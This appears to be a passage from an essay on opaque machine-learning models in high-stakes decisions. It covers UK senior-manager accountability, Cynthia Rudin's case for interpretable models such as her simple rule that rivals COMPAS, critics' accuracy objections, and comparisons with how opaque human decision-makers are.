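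Britain goes further and holds individual managers responsible. Under its rules for senior managers in finance, regulators can punish the manager in charge of the area where a firm broke a rule if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. It is hard to say which steps are reasonable when nobody at the firm can explain the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee gave the Financial Conduct Authority until the end of the year to set out how much assurance it expects from senior managers about AI.

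Under a rule that requires reasonable steps, a manager who had tested the system, limited its orders and arranged for someone to watch it would have a good defence, even without understanding the network. The rule thus turns the usual reply to Matthias's responsibility gap into law, but there may be nobody to punish for a harmful decision that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

### Rudin's case for readable models

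In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be that model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

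Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found a one-sentence rule that predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the rule against their own file and point out a mistake. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin's argument also covers that kind of opacity.

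Rudin also gives a reason to expect that readable models will often do well. If many models fit the same data about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. D'Amour and colleagues warned that training may pick a bad model when so many fit, but Rudin sees an opportunity to look for a good one. Cortesi and colleagues' study of share-price forecasts, in which a short formula did best, supports her view.

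Her critics reply that readable models can be less accurate. Suppose a network misjudges 20% of a lender's 100,000 applicants and a readable model misjudges 21%. The readable model makes 1,000 more mistakes, but it is still the better choice if its readability lets applicants and staff correct at least 1,000 more mistakes than they otherwise would. Nobody can settle this in general, but a lender could measure both the extra mistakes and the extra corrections.

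Requiring a readable model would sacrifice far more performance for images, speech and Go. No one has written a readable program that plays Go like KataGo, and Rudin's strongest claims concern tables of meaningful facts, such as age and income. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), adds that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. This is a fair defence of a network that has passed careful trials, as long as the patients it is used on resemble those in the trials, but it would not cover the hospital network that relied on surgical ink.

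Rudin avoids most of this dispute by proposing that nobody use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. The rule would cover much of what credit agencies do, but not KataGo. However, someone would have to search for the readable model, and a firm that sells a secret one has little reason to. Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require firms offering an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

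### Are people any easier to read?

A loan officer's brain is no easier to read than a neural network, and the reasons officers give can also be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly tended to prefer the rightmost pair. None named its position as the reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), therefore ask whether demanding more from machines than from people is a double standard.

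Courts ask officials and judges for reasons that other people can check against the facts and the rules, and that the decision-maker must then apply to the next case as well. They have never required a complete causal account of each decision, and the law does not require one from machines either. The Court of Justice of the European Union asked Dun & Bradstreet for something similar to such reasons when it preferred an intelligible account to a formula.

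But people and networks are opaque in different ways. A bad loan officer affects only the applicants he or she handles, and a colleague may decide differently. When a bank uses one network everywhere, a fault in it can affect every applicant, just as a fault in the software Waymo's cars share can affect the whole fleet. This is a reason to demand more evidence about the network before the bank uses it, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the officers it replaces.

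A network is also easier to test than a person. An investigator who suspects a bank of marking down applicants from one district could run 10,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the address, through its network overnight if the bank or a court granted access. The investigator couldn't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember having already decided the same case.
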